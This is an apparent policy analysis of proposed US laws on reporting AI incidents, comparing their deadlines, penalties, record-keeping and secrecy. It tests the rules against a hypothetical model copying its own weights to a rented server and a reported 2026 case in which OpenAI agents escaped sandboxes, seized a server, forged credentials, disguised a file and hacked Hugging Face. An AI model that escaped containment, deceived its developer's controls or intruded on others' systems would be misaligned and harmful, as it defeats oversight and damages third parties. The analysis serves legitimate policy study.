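Little is known about the other two Senate bills, though Gold reported that the FTC would have a role in enforcing the Coons-Britt bill. If the reported figures for the Risk Management and Security Act are right, that bill requires reporting and has the longest ordinary deadline of the group.

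### Why some bills have two speeds

A single deadline is hard to set well. With a long one, an agency may hear about an escaped model too late to help contain it, while a short one makes companies rush out reports on incidents that ended weeks before anyone noticed them, when a few more days of investigation would do no harm. Separate deadlines for urgent and less urgent incidents avoid this problem, but the company has to decide which one applies when it knows least about the incident.

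A copy of a model still running on a rented server would probably count as an ongoing risk of serious harm under H.R. 9477, because nobody could be sure what it would do next. It might not meet the FRONTIER Act's stricter test of an imminent risk of death or serious physical injury unless it was doing something that could hurt people.

Moran's bill doesn't set a deadline in hours for urgent reports. Commerce would have to choose one, which has some merit because the right number may depend on the type of incident. But if Commerce were slow to write the rule, companies would know they had to report emergencies quickly but not how many hours they had.

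The FRONTIER Act's urgent deadline has a drafting problem. Its 24 hours run from when the developer "discovers" the incident, whereas the 72 hours for an ordinary report run from when the developer learns enough to form a reasonable belief. A company could therefore argue that its 72 hours began on March 4 but its 24 hours only on March 22, which would make the emergency report due more than two weeks after the ordinary one.

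The second problem is that the urgent report goes to a law enforcement agency with jurisdiction, which might be the FBI or a city police department that has never dealt with an AI model. The 72-hour duty to tell Commerce applies "except as provided in" the paragraph on urgent reports. A court could read this to mean that the urgent report replaces the report to Commerce. The sponsors probably meant companies to make both reports, and adding the words "in addition" would make that clear.

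### What a first report can leave out

Under H.R. 9477, a first report must contain a "detailed description" of what happened, but only to the extent the company knows the details when it files. The report must include when the company discovered the incident, any known or suspected attacker, which safeguards failed, and the likely implications for national security or public safety. As new information emerges, the company must send supplements, which also cover what it is doing to reduce the risk. The bill sets no deadline for them.

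By March 11, the company in the example could report that the model had switched off its own log on March 1, that a large file had left the network, and that engineers had discovered both on March 4. It could add that it had disconnected the model and did not yet know what was in the file or who controlled the server that received it. After March 22, the company would submit a supplement identifying the file as the model's weights.

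Moran's announcement, archived by Capitol Releases, described this arrangement as encouraging good-faith reporting. The bill's clause with that heading instructs Commerce to design rules that make timely filing easier, but it doesn't exempt a company from a penalty if its honest first report turns out to be wrong. The company's good faith would be only one factor in setting the amount.

The FRONTIER Act requires less. A report must give the date of the incident, the reason it qualifies, and whether it involved internal use of a model. The company can amend the report later, but the bill doesn't expressly require it to.

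The bills also differ on which date a report must include. H.R. 9477 requires the date of discovery, and the FRONTIER Act requires the date of the incident. An official needs the discovery date to check whether a report was on time and the incident date to see how long the problem went unnoticed. Both bills let the Commerce Department add to the required contents, so it could ask for both dates.

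### What speed costs in accuracy

A fast report will often omit the most important facts. After the July break-in at Hugging Face, METR's evidence of deception by the agents came out only in late August. A report filed within 72 hours would probably have described the intrusion but not the deception.

A fast report can also be wrong. In the first few days, a spy using a stolen password to steal a model may look much like a model copying itself out. Moran's bill requires companies to name suspected attackers as well as known ones, and Commerce could pass those names to intelligence agencies. A wrong guess could send investigators after the wrong party for weeks. Commerce could limit the damage by requiring companies to mark each statement as confirmed or suspected.

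Writing the report also takes time from the engineers who understand the incident best, who are usually the ones trying to contain it. A one-page notice on the third day takes little of their time, but a detailed report that lawyers review line by line could take a great deal.

These drawbacks seem acceptable for a confidential report that the company can correct. An official who reads an incomplete report on March 7 can call the company, warn other developers or look for the rented server. If no report arrives until March 22, the copy of the model will have been running for three weeks by then. Mistakes would do more harm in a public report, since customers and investors might act on the first version and never see the correction.

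### Who would investigate

Under H.R. 9477, the Commerce Department would receive the reports and enforce the duty to file them. It could inspect a company's records, subpoena witnesses and documents, investigate outside the United States where the law allowed, and order a company to produce material it had left out. After notice and an opportunity for a hearing, the department could impose a penalty itself. If the company didn't pay, Commerce could refer the case to the Attorney General.

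H.R. 9477 generally bars the government from using a report against the company that filed it, but makes an exception for enforcing the reporting duty. Because a report must give the date of discovery, the government could use it to prove that the company reported late. This gives a company that has missed its deadline a reason to report a later discovery date. Knowingly lying to a federal agency is already a crime, but a company could often defend the later date as an honest judgment about when suspicion became belief.

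Under the FRONTIER Act, an under secretary at Commerce would review every report from a developer, but only the U.S. Attorney General or a state attorney general who had opted in could sue for the penalty. State attorneys general would matter most if the federal government lost interest in enforcement. They would generally have to notify the Justice Department before suing, and they could not sue over violations already in a federal case. If the Justice Department sued after a state did, the state case would have to wait.

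For the largest developers, the under secretary could also order an extra assessment by a licensed outside auditor after an incident. The auditor would already have the right to see the company's records and question its staff, so it might find out what happened faster than a government lawyer starting without that access.

The Kill Switch Act assigns investigations to Homeland Security, acting through CISA. The agency could issue subpoenas and, after a hearing, impose penalties, much as Commerce could under Moran's bill.

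S. 5061 has no penalty for failing to report an incident. Its only fine is for releasing a frontier model without giving the National Security Agency the required access. That fine is at least $100,000 a day, with no stated maximum. The Attorney General would first have to warn the company and give it seven days to withdraw the model and provide access.

### The Kill Switch Act's $20 million penalty

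Press accounts of this penalty disagree. The Washington Examiner's *House AI ‘kill switch’ bill unveiled after hack by rogue model* put it at up to $20 million per violation. An article reposted by the Office of Rep. Ted Lieu put it at up to $20 million per day. Roll Call reported up to $2 million per day for failing to comply with the kill-switch requirement and up to $20 million per day for failing to comply with a shutdown order.

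The U.S. House of Representatives text supports Roll Call's account. A late incident report falls under the general maximum penalty of $2 million for each day of a violation. The $20 million daily maximum applies only to violations of the subsection on emergency orders.

That subsection applies to a company that refuses to shut a model down under an emergency order, and also to one that fails to preserve the model's weights and operating data, notify users as far as practicable, or confirm that it has carried out the order. A company that shut its model down at once but erased the operating data could still face the higher penalty.

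### A report filed ten days late

Suppose Congress has enacted H.R. 9477 and the company in the example files its first report on March 21. The report was due on March 11, so it is ten days late. Each day of a continuing violation is a separate offense, so the maximum penalty is:

10 days × $2 million = $20 million

The FRONTIER Act's maximum penalty is $1 million a day, so a report ten days late could cost a company up to $10 million. Under the Kill Switch Act the maximum would again be $20 million, but the company might owe nothing, because the bill forgives a minor violation or technical defect that the company corrects within 30 days of discovering it. Homeland Security would presumably argue that a ten-day delay in reporting an escaped model was not minor. If it lost that argument, companies could take up to 45 days to report, three times as long as the bill appears to allow.

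These penalties are maximums, and an official would probably ask for much less from a company with a clean record. H.R. 9477 requires the Commerce Department to consider the gravity and duration of the violation, the company's culpability and its efforts to comply. The bill does not list the company's size, although the department may consider "other matters as justice may require". A penalty of $20 million would be 4 percent of a year's revenue for a company that took in $500 million, and 0.04 percent for one that took in $50 billion.

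The dispute would probably be about when the reporting period began. If the company persuaded Commerce that it had not reasonably believed an incident had occurred until March 14, its deadline would move to March 21, so its report would be on time and it would owe no penalty.

Because penalties accrue daily, the maximum under H.R. 9477 would reach $730 million after a year of silence. The growing total is a good reason to report early, but it could discourage a company that is already very late from reporting, because filing would reveal a violation that might otherwise go unnoticed. The Kill Switch Act partly addresses this by requiring Homeland Security to consider whether the company voluntarily disclosed its violation. The other two House bills would benefit from a similar provision, or from a penalty cap for companies that come forward before an investigation starts.

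### Which records the company must keep

To prove that the company was late, an investigator would need to know what its engineers had seen by March 4. The best evidence would be the logs and messages from that week, but none of the three House bills clearly requires the company to keep them.

H.R. 9477 lets Commerce inspect records but does not require companies to keep them for any set period. If the company routinely deletes internal messages after 30 days, its messages from March 4 will be gone by early April, possibly before Commerce asks for them.

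The FRONTIER Act's retention rules mostly cover documents written for publication or audit. Developers must keep the passages they redact from public documents for at least five years. Large developers must keep the full reports of their yearly compliance audits for as long as they have a frontier model deployed, plus five years. The very largest developers and their licensed auditors must keep each assessment report and its supporting material for at least five years. These rules would cover raw incident logs only if an auditor had relied on the logs.

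The Kill Switch Act requires a company to preserve a model's weights and operating data only after Homeland Security issues an emergency order. By then the company may have spent two weeks deciding whether to report, and an engineer may have wiped the server.

A better rule would require the company to preserve evidence from the moment the reporting period starts. From March 4, the company would have to keep its logs, its internal messages about the incident and a copy of the model as it was at the time. Large models take up a lot of storage, so the bill could let the company delete the copy once Commerce had closed the case.

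## Who would get to read the report?

Under most of the bills, a company could meet its reporting deadline by telling only the government. None of the published texts requires a company to tell the public promptly about a particular incident.

The bills differ a good deal in how secret the reports would be. Ranked roughly from most secret to most public, they are H.R. 9477, the AI Kill Switch Act, the FRONTIER Act, the voluntary databases of S. 5061 and H.R. 9333, and two transparency bills that the FTC would enforce. It is unclear who would read reports under the Artificial Intelligence Risk Management and Security Act.

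### Who could not use a report under H.R. 9477

Suppose the company in the March 2027 example reports to the Commerce Department that its model copied its own weights to a rented server. Under Moran's H.R. 9477, a journalist who asked Commerce for the report would not get it, because the bill makes everything the company submits "exempt from disclosure" under FOIA.

A FOIA exemption governs requests for records, so it doesn't clearly stop the Secretary of Commerce from making an announcement. Another federal law makes it a crime for officials to release trade secrets without authority, but the Secretary could probably still warn the public in general terms. The bill doesn't require such a warning, or even a yearly count of the reports.

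State law would not help the journalist either, because the information "may not be disclosed under any State or local law that requires disclosure". The sponsors probably had public-records laws in mind, but data-breach laws also require disclosure. A company that had told Commerce about stolen customer data might argue that it no longer had to notify the customers. A court would probably reject that argument, because the clause is under a heading about exemption from disclosure and comes right after the FOIA exemption. Naming public-records laws in the text would remove the doubt.

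Next, suppose the server's owner sues the company. The owner could not use the report as evidence or obtain it through discovery, the process in which each side of a lawsuit demands documents from the other. The same protection covers material the company created "for the sole purpose" of preparing the report, but not the engineers' logs from March 4, which would have existed anyway. A memo that executives used both to brief the board and to draft the report had two purposes, so the owner could probably get it.

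The bar on using a report as evidence protects only the company that filed it. If a spy stole the weights, prosecutors could use the developer's report against the spy. The bill also preserves attorney-client privilege, so a company could show Commerce its lawyers' analysis without having to give it to people who sue it.

No federal, state or local government may use the information "to regulate, or to bring an enforcement action against" the developer. If a report revealed that an advertised safeguard had never worked, the Commerce Department could pass it to the FTC, but the FTC would need evidence from another source to bring a deception case.

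This limit does not stop Commerce from enforcing the reporting duty, or anyone from relying on information obtained independently. Agencies may also use a report to respond to, reduce or prevent a risk to national security or public safety. This exception is very wide. For example, if a report showed that a model's safeguards were easy to get around, Commerce could presumably restrict the model's export, as it did with two Anthropic models in June 2026, because that would reduce a risk. The limit on regulators would therefore matter mostly in ordinary consumer protection.

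The protections would apply at any agency that received a report, but the sharing clause covers only federal agencies. If a report revealed a flaw in software that every AI developer used, the intelligence services could read about it, but Commerce could warn the other developers only if it decided that a warning was a permitted way to reduce the risk.

### The ten members of Congress who would be told

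H.R. 9477 also requires the Secretary of Commerce to inform ten members of Congress about certain reports:

- In the House, they are the Speaker, the minority leader, and the chairs of the Science, Energy and Commerce, and Intelligence committees.
- In the Senate, they are the majority leader, the minority leader, and the chairs of the Commerce, Energy and Natural Resources, and Intelligence committees.

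The majority party in each chamber holds four of the five places on the list. The list leaves out each committee's ranking member, who is its senior minority-party member. If control of Congress changes in January, the party that loses its majorities will lose most of its access to the report.

The list also omits the Armed Services and Homeland Security committees, which is strange for a bill about national security. If a foreign government stole the weights of a model the military used, nobody would have to tell the committees that oversee the military.

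The Secretary must inform the ten members within 48 hours when a report presents "an imminent or ongoing risk of serious harm". The 48 hours start when Commerce receives the report, not when the incident occurs.

Commerce would have 30 days to tell Congress about other reports, but the clause that sets this deadline seems to contain a drafting mistake. It applies to reports "submitted under paragraph (2)", and paragraph (2) in that part of the bill is about supplemental reports. If a company stops a theft of its weights, files a complete first report and has nothing to add, no clause requires Commerce to tell anyone in Congress. The drafters may have meant a different paragraph (2), which lists reportable activity. If so, Congress would hear about every report within 30 days.

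The Secretary must "inform" the ten members of a report but need not give them a copy. The bill does not require the members to keep the information secret, because its restrictions apply to other agencies that receive a report, and Congress is not an agency under the bill's definition. The Constitution protects members from lawsuits and prosecution over what they say on the floor, so any of the ten could make an incident public there, although the chambers have their own rules about classified material.

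### What users would learn under the AI Kill Switch Act

The AI Kill Switch Act has a much shorter confidentiality clause. Under the House text, FOIA and state, local and tribal open-records laws would not apply to "nonpublic information" that companies submit. The exemption covers only nonpublic information, so it would not protect anything a company had already announced.

The bill doesn't bar the use of reports as evidence or limit how regulators can use them. Someone suing a company could ask a court to make the company hand over its report. This makes the reports more useful to outsiders, but it also gives a company's lawyers a reason to keep them short.

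The company would have to notify anyone else only if Homeland Security ordered it to restrict or shut down a model. It would then have to tell the model's operators and users, as far as practicable, about the order and how it might affect them. A notice to millions of chatbot users would become public almost immediately, but it would not have to explain what the model had done.

After an order, Homeland Security would also have to send Congress a report naming the company and stating the determination behind the order. The bill sets no deadline for this report and does not require anyone to publish it. If the company challenged the order in court, some of the facts might appear in the filings, which are normally public unless a judge seals them.

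If Homeland Security issued no order, no one would have to tell users or Congress about an incident. Suppose a model changed its own safety restrictions and engineers changed them back the same afternoon. The company would have to report this to the department within 15 days, but the department could keep the report in its files indefinitely.

### What the FRONTIER Act would publish

The FRONTIER Act requires companies to publish a lot about their models and safety practices but treats incident reports as confidential. The sponsors' summary, *FRONTIER Act Section by Section* (Office of Rep. Trahan, 2026), describes "publication" of audit reports and "reporting" of critical safety incidents to the under secretary of commerce. The clauses described here are from the July text, which Trahan has since revised.

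In the U.S. Congress text, companies submit incident reports "confidentially", and the under secretary must limit access to staff with "a specific need to know". That seems to rule out publishing the reports. State attorneys general who opt in would also receive them, so more people in government could read them than under any of the other bills.

The FRONTIER Act's only FOIA exemption covers material submitted under the section on licensed outside auditors. Incident reports come under a different section, so a journalist could request one, and Commerce would have to rely on FOIA's general exemptions, such as those for confidential business information and classified material. These might well be enough to withhold a report, but Commerce would have to justify them case by case.

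Even the auditors' exemption may be vulnerable. FOIA exempts records that other statutes protect, but a statute enacted since 2009 qualifies only if it specifically cites the paragraph of FOIA containing that exemption. The FRONTIER Act cites only FOIA as a whole.

The bill also does not override state public-records laws, whereas Moran's and Lieu's bills do. If 30 state attorneys general opted in, a journalist could request the report under 30 states' laws. Many states exempt records of investigations, so most of these requests might fail, but the journalist would need only one to succeed.

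Three kinds of public document could mention an incident. One is the yearly audit of whether a large developer has followed its safety framework. The developer would have to publish a redacted copy and a summary within 30 days of receiving the audit. The audit must describe "material deviations" from the framework, so it might mention an incident that the company had handled badly but leave out one that it had handled exactly as promised.

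The very largest developers would also have to publish the assessments that their licensed auditors must write at least every six months. Suppose a model escapes on March 1, 2028, and the company receives the next assessment on June 30. The company could wait until July 30 to publish it, almost five months after the escape. The publication clause covers only these regular assessments, so an auditor's seven-day supplemental report could stay confidential.

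The third kind of document comes closest to publicly disclosing a particular event. If a model posed an imminent catastrophic risk, the Secretary of Commerce could issue a provisional order restricting it and later replace that order with a final one. The Secretary would have to publish every final order, with redactions where necessary. Each final order would have to name the developer and the model and describe the circumstances that created the risk.

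The bill doesn't require publication of provisional orders, which can last up to 45 days. If the Secretary served one on March 10, 2028, the company could ask for a hearing by March 20, and the Secretary would then have until April 19 to decide. The Secretary would have to issue any final order by April 24, but the bill sets no deadline for publishing it. The public could read a decision to withdraw the provisional order, but nobody would have to publish anything if the order lapsed.

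Congress would hear much sooner, because the Secretary would have three days to send any emergency order, even a provisional one, to the Senate Commerce Committee, the House Energy and Commerce Committee and both Judiciary committees. The notice would go to the whole committees, so members of both parties could see it. But Congress would get only yearly totals for most incidents, because most would never lead to an emergency order.

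The July text would also have barred states from imposing new duties on developers to report incidents to a government, or to tell the public about their risk policies, test results or models' capabilities where these related to catastrophic risk. A state law requiring companies to announce incidents to the public does not fit neatly into either category, though a developer would presumably argue that news of a model's escape was information about its capabilities. Trahan's December revision would reportedly leave stronger state laws in force.

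### The voluntary databases

Of the Senate bills with published text, only Warner's S. 5061 would make accounts of individual incidents public. The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) would decide which incidents to include in its public database, giving priority to those involving critical infrastructure, very severe harm or widely used products. NIST would also have to identify causes, such as misuse or how the system was deployed.

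The bill protects the anonymity of "those affected" but does not define the term. A hospital whose patients were hurt by a faulty system is clearly affected. A developer whose model weights were stolen may be too, in which case the entry might describe the theft without identifying the developer.

NIST would have to consult the developer or provider before publishing information about a safety incident. The developer could not veto publication but could delay it, because the bill sets no time limit for the consultation. The requirement does not mention security incidents, so NIST could publish an entry about stolen weights without consulting the developer. This seems backward, since the developer is especially likely to know which details of a security incident would help another attacker.

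The original submissions would get stronger protection than reports under Moran's bill. S. 5061 requires NIST to withhold the submissions unless an affected party consents to having its name included. A strict reading could leave the database with little except incidents that newspapers had already covered. NIST would probably treat an anonymized summary as separate from the original submission, and the bill would be clearer if it included that distinction.

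S. 5061 would also create a registry of frontier models "that are available to the public", but it doesn't expressly require NIST to publish the registry itself. Companies would have to register each model before releasing it. The registry would help officials track which models exist, but it wouldn't have to include a model's history of incidents.

Anyone can read the catalogs of software flaws that the bill would extend to AI. But the bill also orders a review of the Vulnerabilities Equities Process, which federal agencies use to decide whether to tell a software maker about a flaw they have found or keep it secret for their own use. If that process covered AI, the government could find a way around a popular model's safeguards and not tell the developer.

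H.R. 9333, the House Science Committee's voluntary scheme, mainly covers flaws. Its database could help a hospital choose a safer model but might not record that a model had caused an accident.

Both schemes depend on someone choosing to report. Warner's database could draw on outsiders and the press, so a company could not keep a widely known incident out by staying silent, but its silence would keep out an escape that only its own staff knew about.

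### The AI Foundation Model Transparency Act

The AI Foundation Model Transparency Act, H.R. 8094, would direct the FTC to set transparency requirements so that companies made information about their models available to consumers, according to a March 26 summary from the Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs (2026). It would cover general-purpose models with at least 1 billion parameters, according to LegisLetter's *H.R. 8094*. That threshold is very low compared with the size of frontier models, although the sponsors also intend to protect small companies and researchers.

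Companies would post the information on their own websites in plain language and send it to a central FTC website in machine-readable form. The information would include the sources of training data, the model's purpose, its known limitations, test results, and how the company tracks and responds to incidents.

The last item is about a procedure. A company could comply by publishing a statement such as this:

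> Our safety team reviews every serious incident within 24 hours and notifies affected customers where appropriate.

If one of the company's models escaped the next day, the statement would still be accurate, and the company would not have to update it. The FRONTIER Act has the same limitation. It requires a large developer's published framework to explain how the developer identifies and responds to critical safety incidents, but not to list any incidents.

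Published procedures are still useful. A customer can see whether a developer has a plan before an incident, and a regulator can later compare what the company did with what it promised. Alston Privacy notes that H.R. 8094 creates no new penalties but treats violations of its requirements as violations of the FTC Act. A company that published a false account of how it handled incidents could therefore face an FTC case.

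The information could go out of date if companies disclose it in system cards, the documents that developers publish about a model's abilities, tests and risks, usually when they release it. ConductAtlas' *5 Things To Know* reports that the FTC would have to let companies comply with some or all of the act by putting the required information in a system card. A card published in January would not mention a model's escape in June unless someone updated it. FedScoop reports that the proposal requires transparency throughout a system's "lifecycle", which suggests some updating, but not necessarily an account of each incident.

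The main concern behind the proposal has been consumer harm. Rep. Don Beyer (D-Va.) defended it to FedScoop with examples of biased models that wrongly reject loan applications or lead to faulty medical decisions. FedScoop also reports that the proposal exempts "fully open-source" models. The exemption makes some sense where outsiders can already inspect a model, but inspection does not show what the model has done on other people's computers.

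Companies may accept rules like these fairly easily. The industry group TechNet supports federal transparency rules, according to Bloomberg Government's *AI Transparency Requirements Emerge as Congress Crafts Framework*. The same article quotes Neil Chilson, a former FTC chief technologist, who thinks companies might be wary of letting that agency write the rules.

### The Coons-Britt-Schatz-Lankford bill

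The transparency bill four senators announced in September could go further, but it is unclear whether the disclosure requirements Gold reported cover individual incidents.

The senators' "nutrition label" letter, published by the Office of Sen. Britt, is still the best evidence for a broad reading, because a theft of model weights or a model's escape would count as a new development in security. The senators argued that such information would help outside evaluators, governments and consumers assess a model's risks.

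The signers of a letter can ask for more than they later put in a bill. If the bill requires companies to update their public documents whenever a model causes a serious security incident, it would create a public disclosure duty. If it requires only a description of the model at release, it belongs in the same category as H.R. 8094.

The table lists the proposals in order of publicity, except for the last, which is too uncertain to place.

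| Proposal | Must a company report incidents? | Who receives the report | What the public could read |
|---|---|---|---|
| H.R. 9477 (Moran) | Yes | Commerce, which may share it with other federal agencies | Nothing required |
| AI Kill Switch Act | Yes | Homeland Security | Notices to users after an order |
| FRONTIER Act, as introduced | Yes | Commerce, and state attorneys general who opt in | Safety frameworks, redacted audits and final emergency orders |
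| H.R. 9333 | No | A voluntary federal program | Entries in a national database |
| S. 5061 (Warner) | No | NIST | Anonymized accounts of incidents |
| H.R. 8094 | No | Nobody | Facts about models, and procedures for handling incidents |
| Coons-Britt-Schatz-Lankford bill | Unclear | Unclear | Company disclosures, possibly including incidents |
| AI Risk Management and Security Act | Reportedly yes | Unclear | Unclear |

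### Ways to combine secrecy and publicity

A law could call for a redacted notice as a compromise between publishing the whole report and keeping it secret. In the March example, the company might announce that one of its models had copied its weights to an outside server, but leave out how the model got past the network controls.

The value of such a notice depends on who decides what to leave out. The FRONTIER Act lets developers redact their published documents to protect their "risk-prevention mechanisms". A company could use this clause to hide the failure of a safeguard, since a safeguard is a risk-prevention mechanism. The bill partly addresses this for the licensed auditors' assessments by letting federal officials and participating state attorneys general ask the under secretary to review a redaction they consider too broad. The under secretary has 30 days to decide. Journalists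 and researchers cannot ask for a review. According to ConductAtlas, H.R. 8094 would require companies to identify and briefly justify each redaction, so readers would at least know that something is missing.

Delayed release suits information that is dangerous only for a while, such as a flaw that engineers are still fixing. The SEC's rule for public companies already allows time-limited delays for national security. The FRONTIER Act's delay for models deployed confidentially has no time limit. It lasts until the developer deploys the model in some other way, so it could become permanent secrecy if that never happens.

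Yearly totals reveal the least information. New York's RAISE Act exempts incident reports from the state's public-records law but requires an annual report of anonymized, aggregated information starting January 1, 2028, according to IRMI's *The New York Responsible Artificial Intelligence Safety and Education (RAISE)*. The state office may add anything it considers relevant to frontier model safety. The FRONTIER Act would require similar totals from the same date, but they would go to Congress and the president and would not have to be published.

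Totals can show whether incidents are becoming more common, but only slowly, because an incident in early January might not appear until the following year's report. Anonymity is also hard to preserve when there are so few large developers. If a report listed a single theft of weights, readers might guess which company had lost them, and an official who wanted to prevent this would have to make the report even vaguer.

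The remaining option is to warn the people an incident affects. None of the three House bills requires a developer to tell another company that the developer's model has broken into that company's systems. The Kill Switch Act's notices go to a model's operators and users, not its victims, and are sent only after an order. Data-breach laws would fill this gap only if the model had reached personal information.

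A direct warning can stay private if only a few people need it. The owner of the rented server could delete the copied model without telling anyone else. But if a company had to warn a million customers, one of them would soon tell a reporter.

A law could use all four methods for the same incident. In the March example, the company would warn the server's owner on March 4 and publish a two-sentence notice a week later. It would publish a fuller account once engineers had fixed the flaw in the network controls, and the government would count the incident in its totals for 2027.

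## What would the public have learned about the July 2026 OpenAI breach?

The attack on Hugging Face is the best real-world test of these rules because both companies published dated accounts. OpenAI identified its own models as the source about a day after making the connection. It took another five weeks to disclose that its staff had seen warning signs since May.

### From the first warning to the full account

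In May 2026, OpenAI was training new research models in sandboxes, isolated computers meant to keep a model away from the internet and other systems. According to the technical report OpenAI published on August 26, the models had found a way onto the internet by May 26.

| Date in 2026 | What happened | Who knew at the time |
|---|---|---|
| May 26 | Agents in training reach the internet without permission | A team inside OpenAI, which noticed at around this time |
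| June 27 | A monitoring tool flags agents probing OpenAI's research network | On-call staff, who let the evaluation continue |
| July 5 | OpenAI finds that agents have taken administrator control of an internal server | OpenAI's incident responders |
| July 8 | Agents reach the internet again, after OpenAI has rebuilt the server | Apparently nobody |
| July 11–13 | Agents break into Hugging Face's production systems | Hugging Face, within days |
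| July 16 | Hugging Face announces an attack by an unidentified AI agent | The public and law enforcement |
| July 20 | OpenAI connects the attack to its own test, a day after an internal alert | OpenAI and Hugging Face |
| July 21 | OpenAI announces that its models were responsible | The public |
| August 26 | OpenAI publishes its technical report, including the earlier warnings | The public |

The government first heard about the attack from the victim, Hugging Face. The company's July 16 notice, *Security incident disclosure* (2026), mentioned a report to law enforcement but said the company did not know which model had powered the attacker. OpenAI later said that it had also been in touch with the authorities, but the date is unclear. By July 23, Michael Kratsios, President Trump's technology adviser, had received a briefing and Senator Warner had spoken with OpenAI employees, according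 to Reuters' *White House monitors OpenAI's 'rogue' AI incident, lawmakers propose 'kill switch'* (2026). Other members of Congress had to ask for information, and in a letter of July 31 the House Homeland Security Committee Democrats (2026) requested a briefing from OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman.

In its first public statement, OpenAI (2026) wrote that its security team had discovered the activity internally, but did not mention that its staff had traced suspicious activity to the same kind of evaluation on June 27 and decided not to stop it. A week later, the company added that its agents had also got into four accounts on four other services during the incident. The warnings from May and June became public only with the August report, which Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) summarized as a record of signals that OpenAI missed or failed to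 act on.

For those early warnings, the public depends mostly on OpenAI's own account. The outside investigators, METR and Redwood Research, could study only the 18 days from June 26 to July 13. They also agreed not to examine how well OpenAI's safeguards had worked or how well it had responded, Mission Local reports. California's attorney general sued the company in November, four months after the attack, and the case may reveal more. The suit alleges that a lack of safeguards led to the hack, according to CalMatters' *California is suing OpenAI over its ‘rogue’ AI agent hack* (2026).

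### The deadlines, counted from July 20

The answers below describe what the public would have learned if all the rules had been in force that summer, OpenAI had been a listed company, and the Commerce Department had already designated its models under H.R. 9477. July 20 is the fairest starting date because OpenAI found evidence that day tying its agents to Hugging Face, though some reporting periods might have started with the alert on July 19. An asterisk marks an answer that depends on interpretation.

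| Rule | Did it cover the attack? | Last lawful date for a report | Who would have read it | What the rule would have given the public by then |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SEC four-day rule | Perhaps* | July 24, or later if the company took longer to decide* | Anyone | A short filing, if the attack was material |
| SB 53 | No, according to state officials* | August 4, if it had applied | Office of Emergency Services | Nothing |
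| H.R. 9477 (Moran) | Yes | July 27* | Commerce, other federal agencies, possibly ten members of Congress | Nothing |
| FRONTIER Act, as introduced | Probably* | July 23 | Commerce, and state attorneys general who opted in | Nothing |
| AI Kill Switch Act | Probably not* | August 4, if it had applied | Homeland Security | Nothing |
| AI Risk Management and Security Act | Unknown | Reportedly August 19, or July 23 for an imminent threat to national security | Unknown | Unknown |

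Only the SEC rule would have made anything public, and only if the attack was material to shareholders. The agents had taken administrator control of part of OpenAI's research network, so there was a cybersecurity incident on the company's systems. Materiality is harder to judge. OpenAI said that the attack had no effect on customer data or its products, which suggests it was not material. But OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) says that the company delayed training runs for its most advanced models, and investors in an AI developer may well care about a delay to the next model. A cautious company would probably have filed, though a less cautious one could have spent weeks deciding whether the attack was material.

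The answer is clearest under H.R. 9477, whose entry on evading oversight covers attempts to gain unauthorized access to systems. The bill's exclusion for tests would probably not have covered the incident, because OpenAI designed the evaluation to measure hacking skill and did not mean to provoke an escape. The exclusion also does not apply to a model in production use, and one of the models involved, GPT-5.6 Sol, seems to have been available to customers already.

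OpenAI could still have argued that an evaluation in which agents are told to hack is designed to elicit this behavior. Even if it won that argument, it would have had to report the incident under the separate entry on cyber capabilities, which has no exclusion for tests. The agents had found unknown flaws in real software and combined them to break into a real company's systems, which is strong evidence of such a capability.

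Commerce would then have had to judge whether the report described an ongoing risk of serious harm. If it found one, ten congressional leaders and committee chairs would have been told within 48 hours. The House Democrats who wrote to Altman would not have been among them, because the bill's list omits the Homeland Security committees.

Under the FRONTIER Act, what the public would have learned depends on the meaning of "loss of control", which the bill does not define. The post *Congress moves at tech pace* reads the phrase as covering any model that breaks out of its sandbox, though its author says they have no legal training. That reading seems right for this case, because the agents were on the internet for eleven days before OpenAI's alert of July 19, and a developer can hardly control agents it does not know have left the sandbox. Applying the Act also requires assuming that the main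 model passed the bill's computing threshold, since OpenAI has described the model only as comparable in scale to GPT-5.6 Sol.

The AI Kill Switch Act would probably not have required a report about the attack on Hugging Face, because the attack grew out of structured testing. *OpenAI Models Hack Hugging Face*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI, explains how this could happen. Sponsors cited the attack when they introduced the bill, but the draft is dated July 13, three days before Hugging Face's announcement, so the drafters were not thinking of this case. Homeland Security could argue that the test ended once the agents reached the internet, and it might win. But the bill should settle the point explicitly, because it would give the government power to shut down escaped models.

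California's officials decided that SB 53 did not require a report, but OpenAI's later account makes that decision look weaker. According to the technical report, agents forged administrator credentials and stored a doctored file under a trusted name, both of which resemble deception aimed at the developer's controls. The law also requires that the event demonstrate a materially increased catastrophic risk. OpenAI called the attack "unprecedented" on July 21 and a "warning shot" in August, so it would find it awkward to argue that the event revealed no new danger. The table still follows the officials' view because it is the only one on record from the office that receives the reports.

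OpenAI announced the breach on July 21, before every date in the table. That speaks well of the company, but it is weak evidence that developers will disclose incidents that outsiders are unlikely to trace to them. Hugging Face had already published its own notice, and its investigators had found the name of an OpenAI server in their evidence, so they might soon have identified OpenAI on their own. OpenAI faced no such pressure after the hijacking of the German website in May, and it did not announce that incident.

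If OpenAI had also kept quiet in July, the House bills would have changed only what officials knew. On July 27, Commerce could have had a detailed account under H.R. 9477, while the public would still have had a notice about an unnamed attacker.

### The warnings before the attack

Counting from July 20 is generous to OpenAI, because its staff had seen signs of trouble much earlier.

On June 27, responders linked the suspicious activity to an evaluation. Its agents were leaving messages for one another on an internal server and using that server to reach other parts of the network. This already looks like an attempt to gain unauthorized access, so H.R. 9477 would have required a report by July 4. The FRONTIER Act would have required one by June 30 if its term "loss of control" covers agents that have not yet left the company's network.

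The July 5 discovery was more serious because the agents had taken over the server by then. On the same reading, the FRONTIER Act would have required a report within 72 hours, by July 8, three days before the break-in at Hugging Face began on July 11. H.R. 9477 would have required one within seven days, by July 12, while the attack was still under way.

An earlier report probably would not have prevented the attack, because OpenAI believed it had fixed the problem. It told JFrog, the maker of the server software, about the flaw on July 6 and resumed its cybersecurity evaluations the next day. A Commerce official who received a short form on July 8 would have needed unusual insight to ask whether the agents might find a second way out, which they did that same day. But the official could at least have asked why OpenAI had resumed the evaluations so quickly, which nobody outside the company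 had the chance to do.

OpenAI might also have missed the deadline without trying to hide anything. The people who led the response on July 5 did not understand the significance of the agents' messages, although another team had seen such messages, and unauthorized internet access, in late May. The FRONTIER Act does not specify whether facts known to separate teams count together as the company's knowledge.

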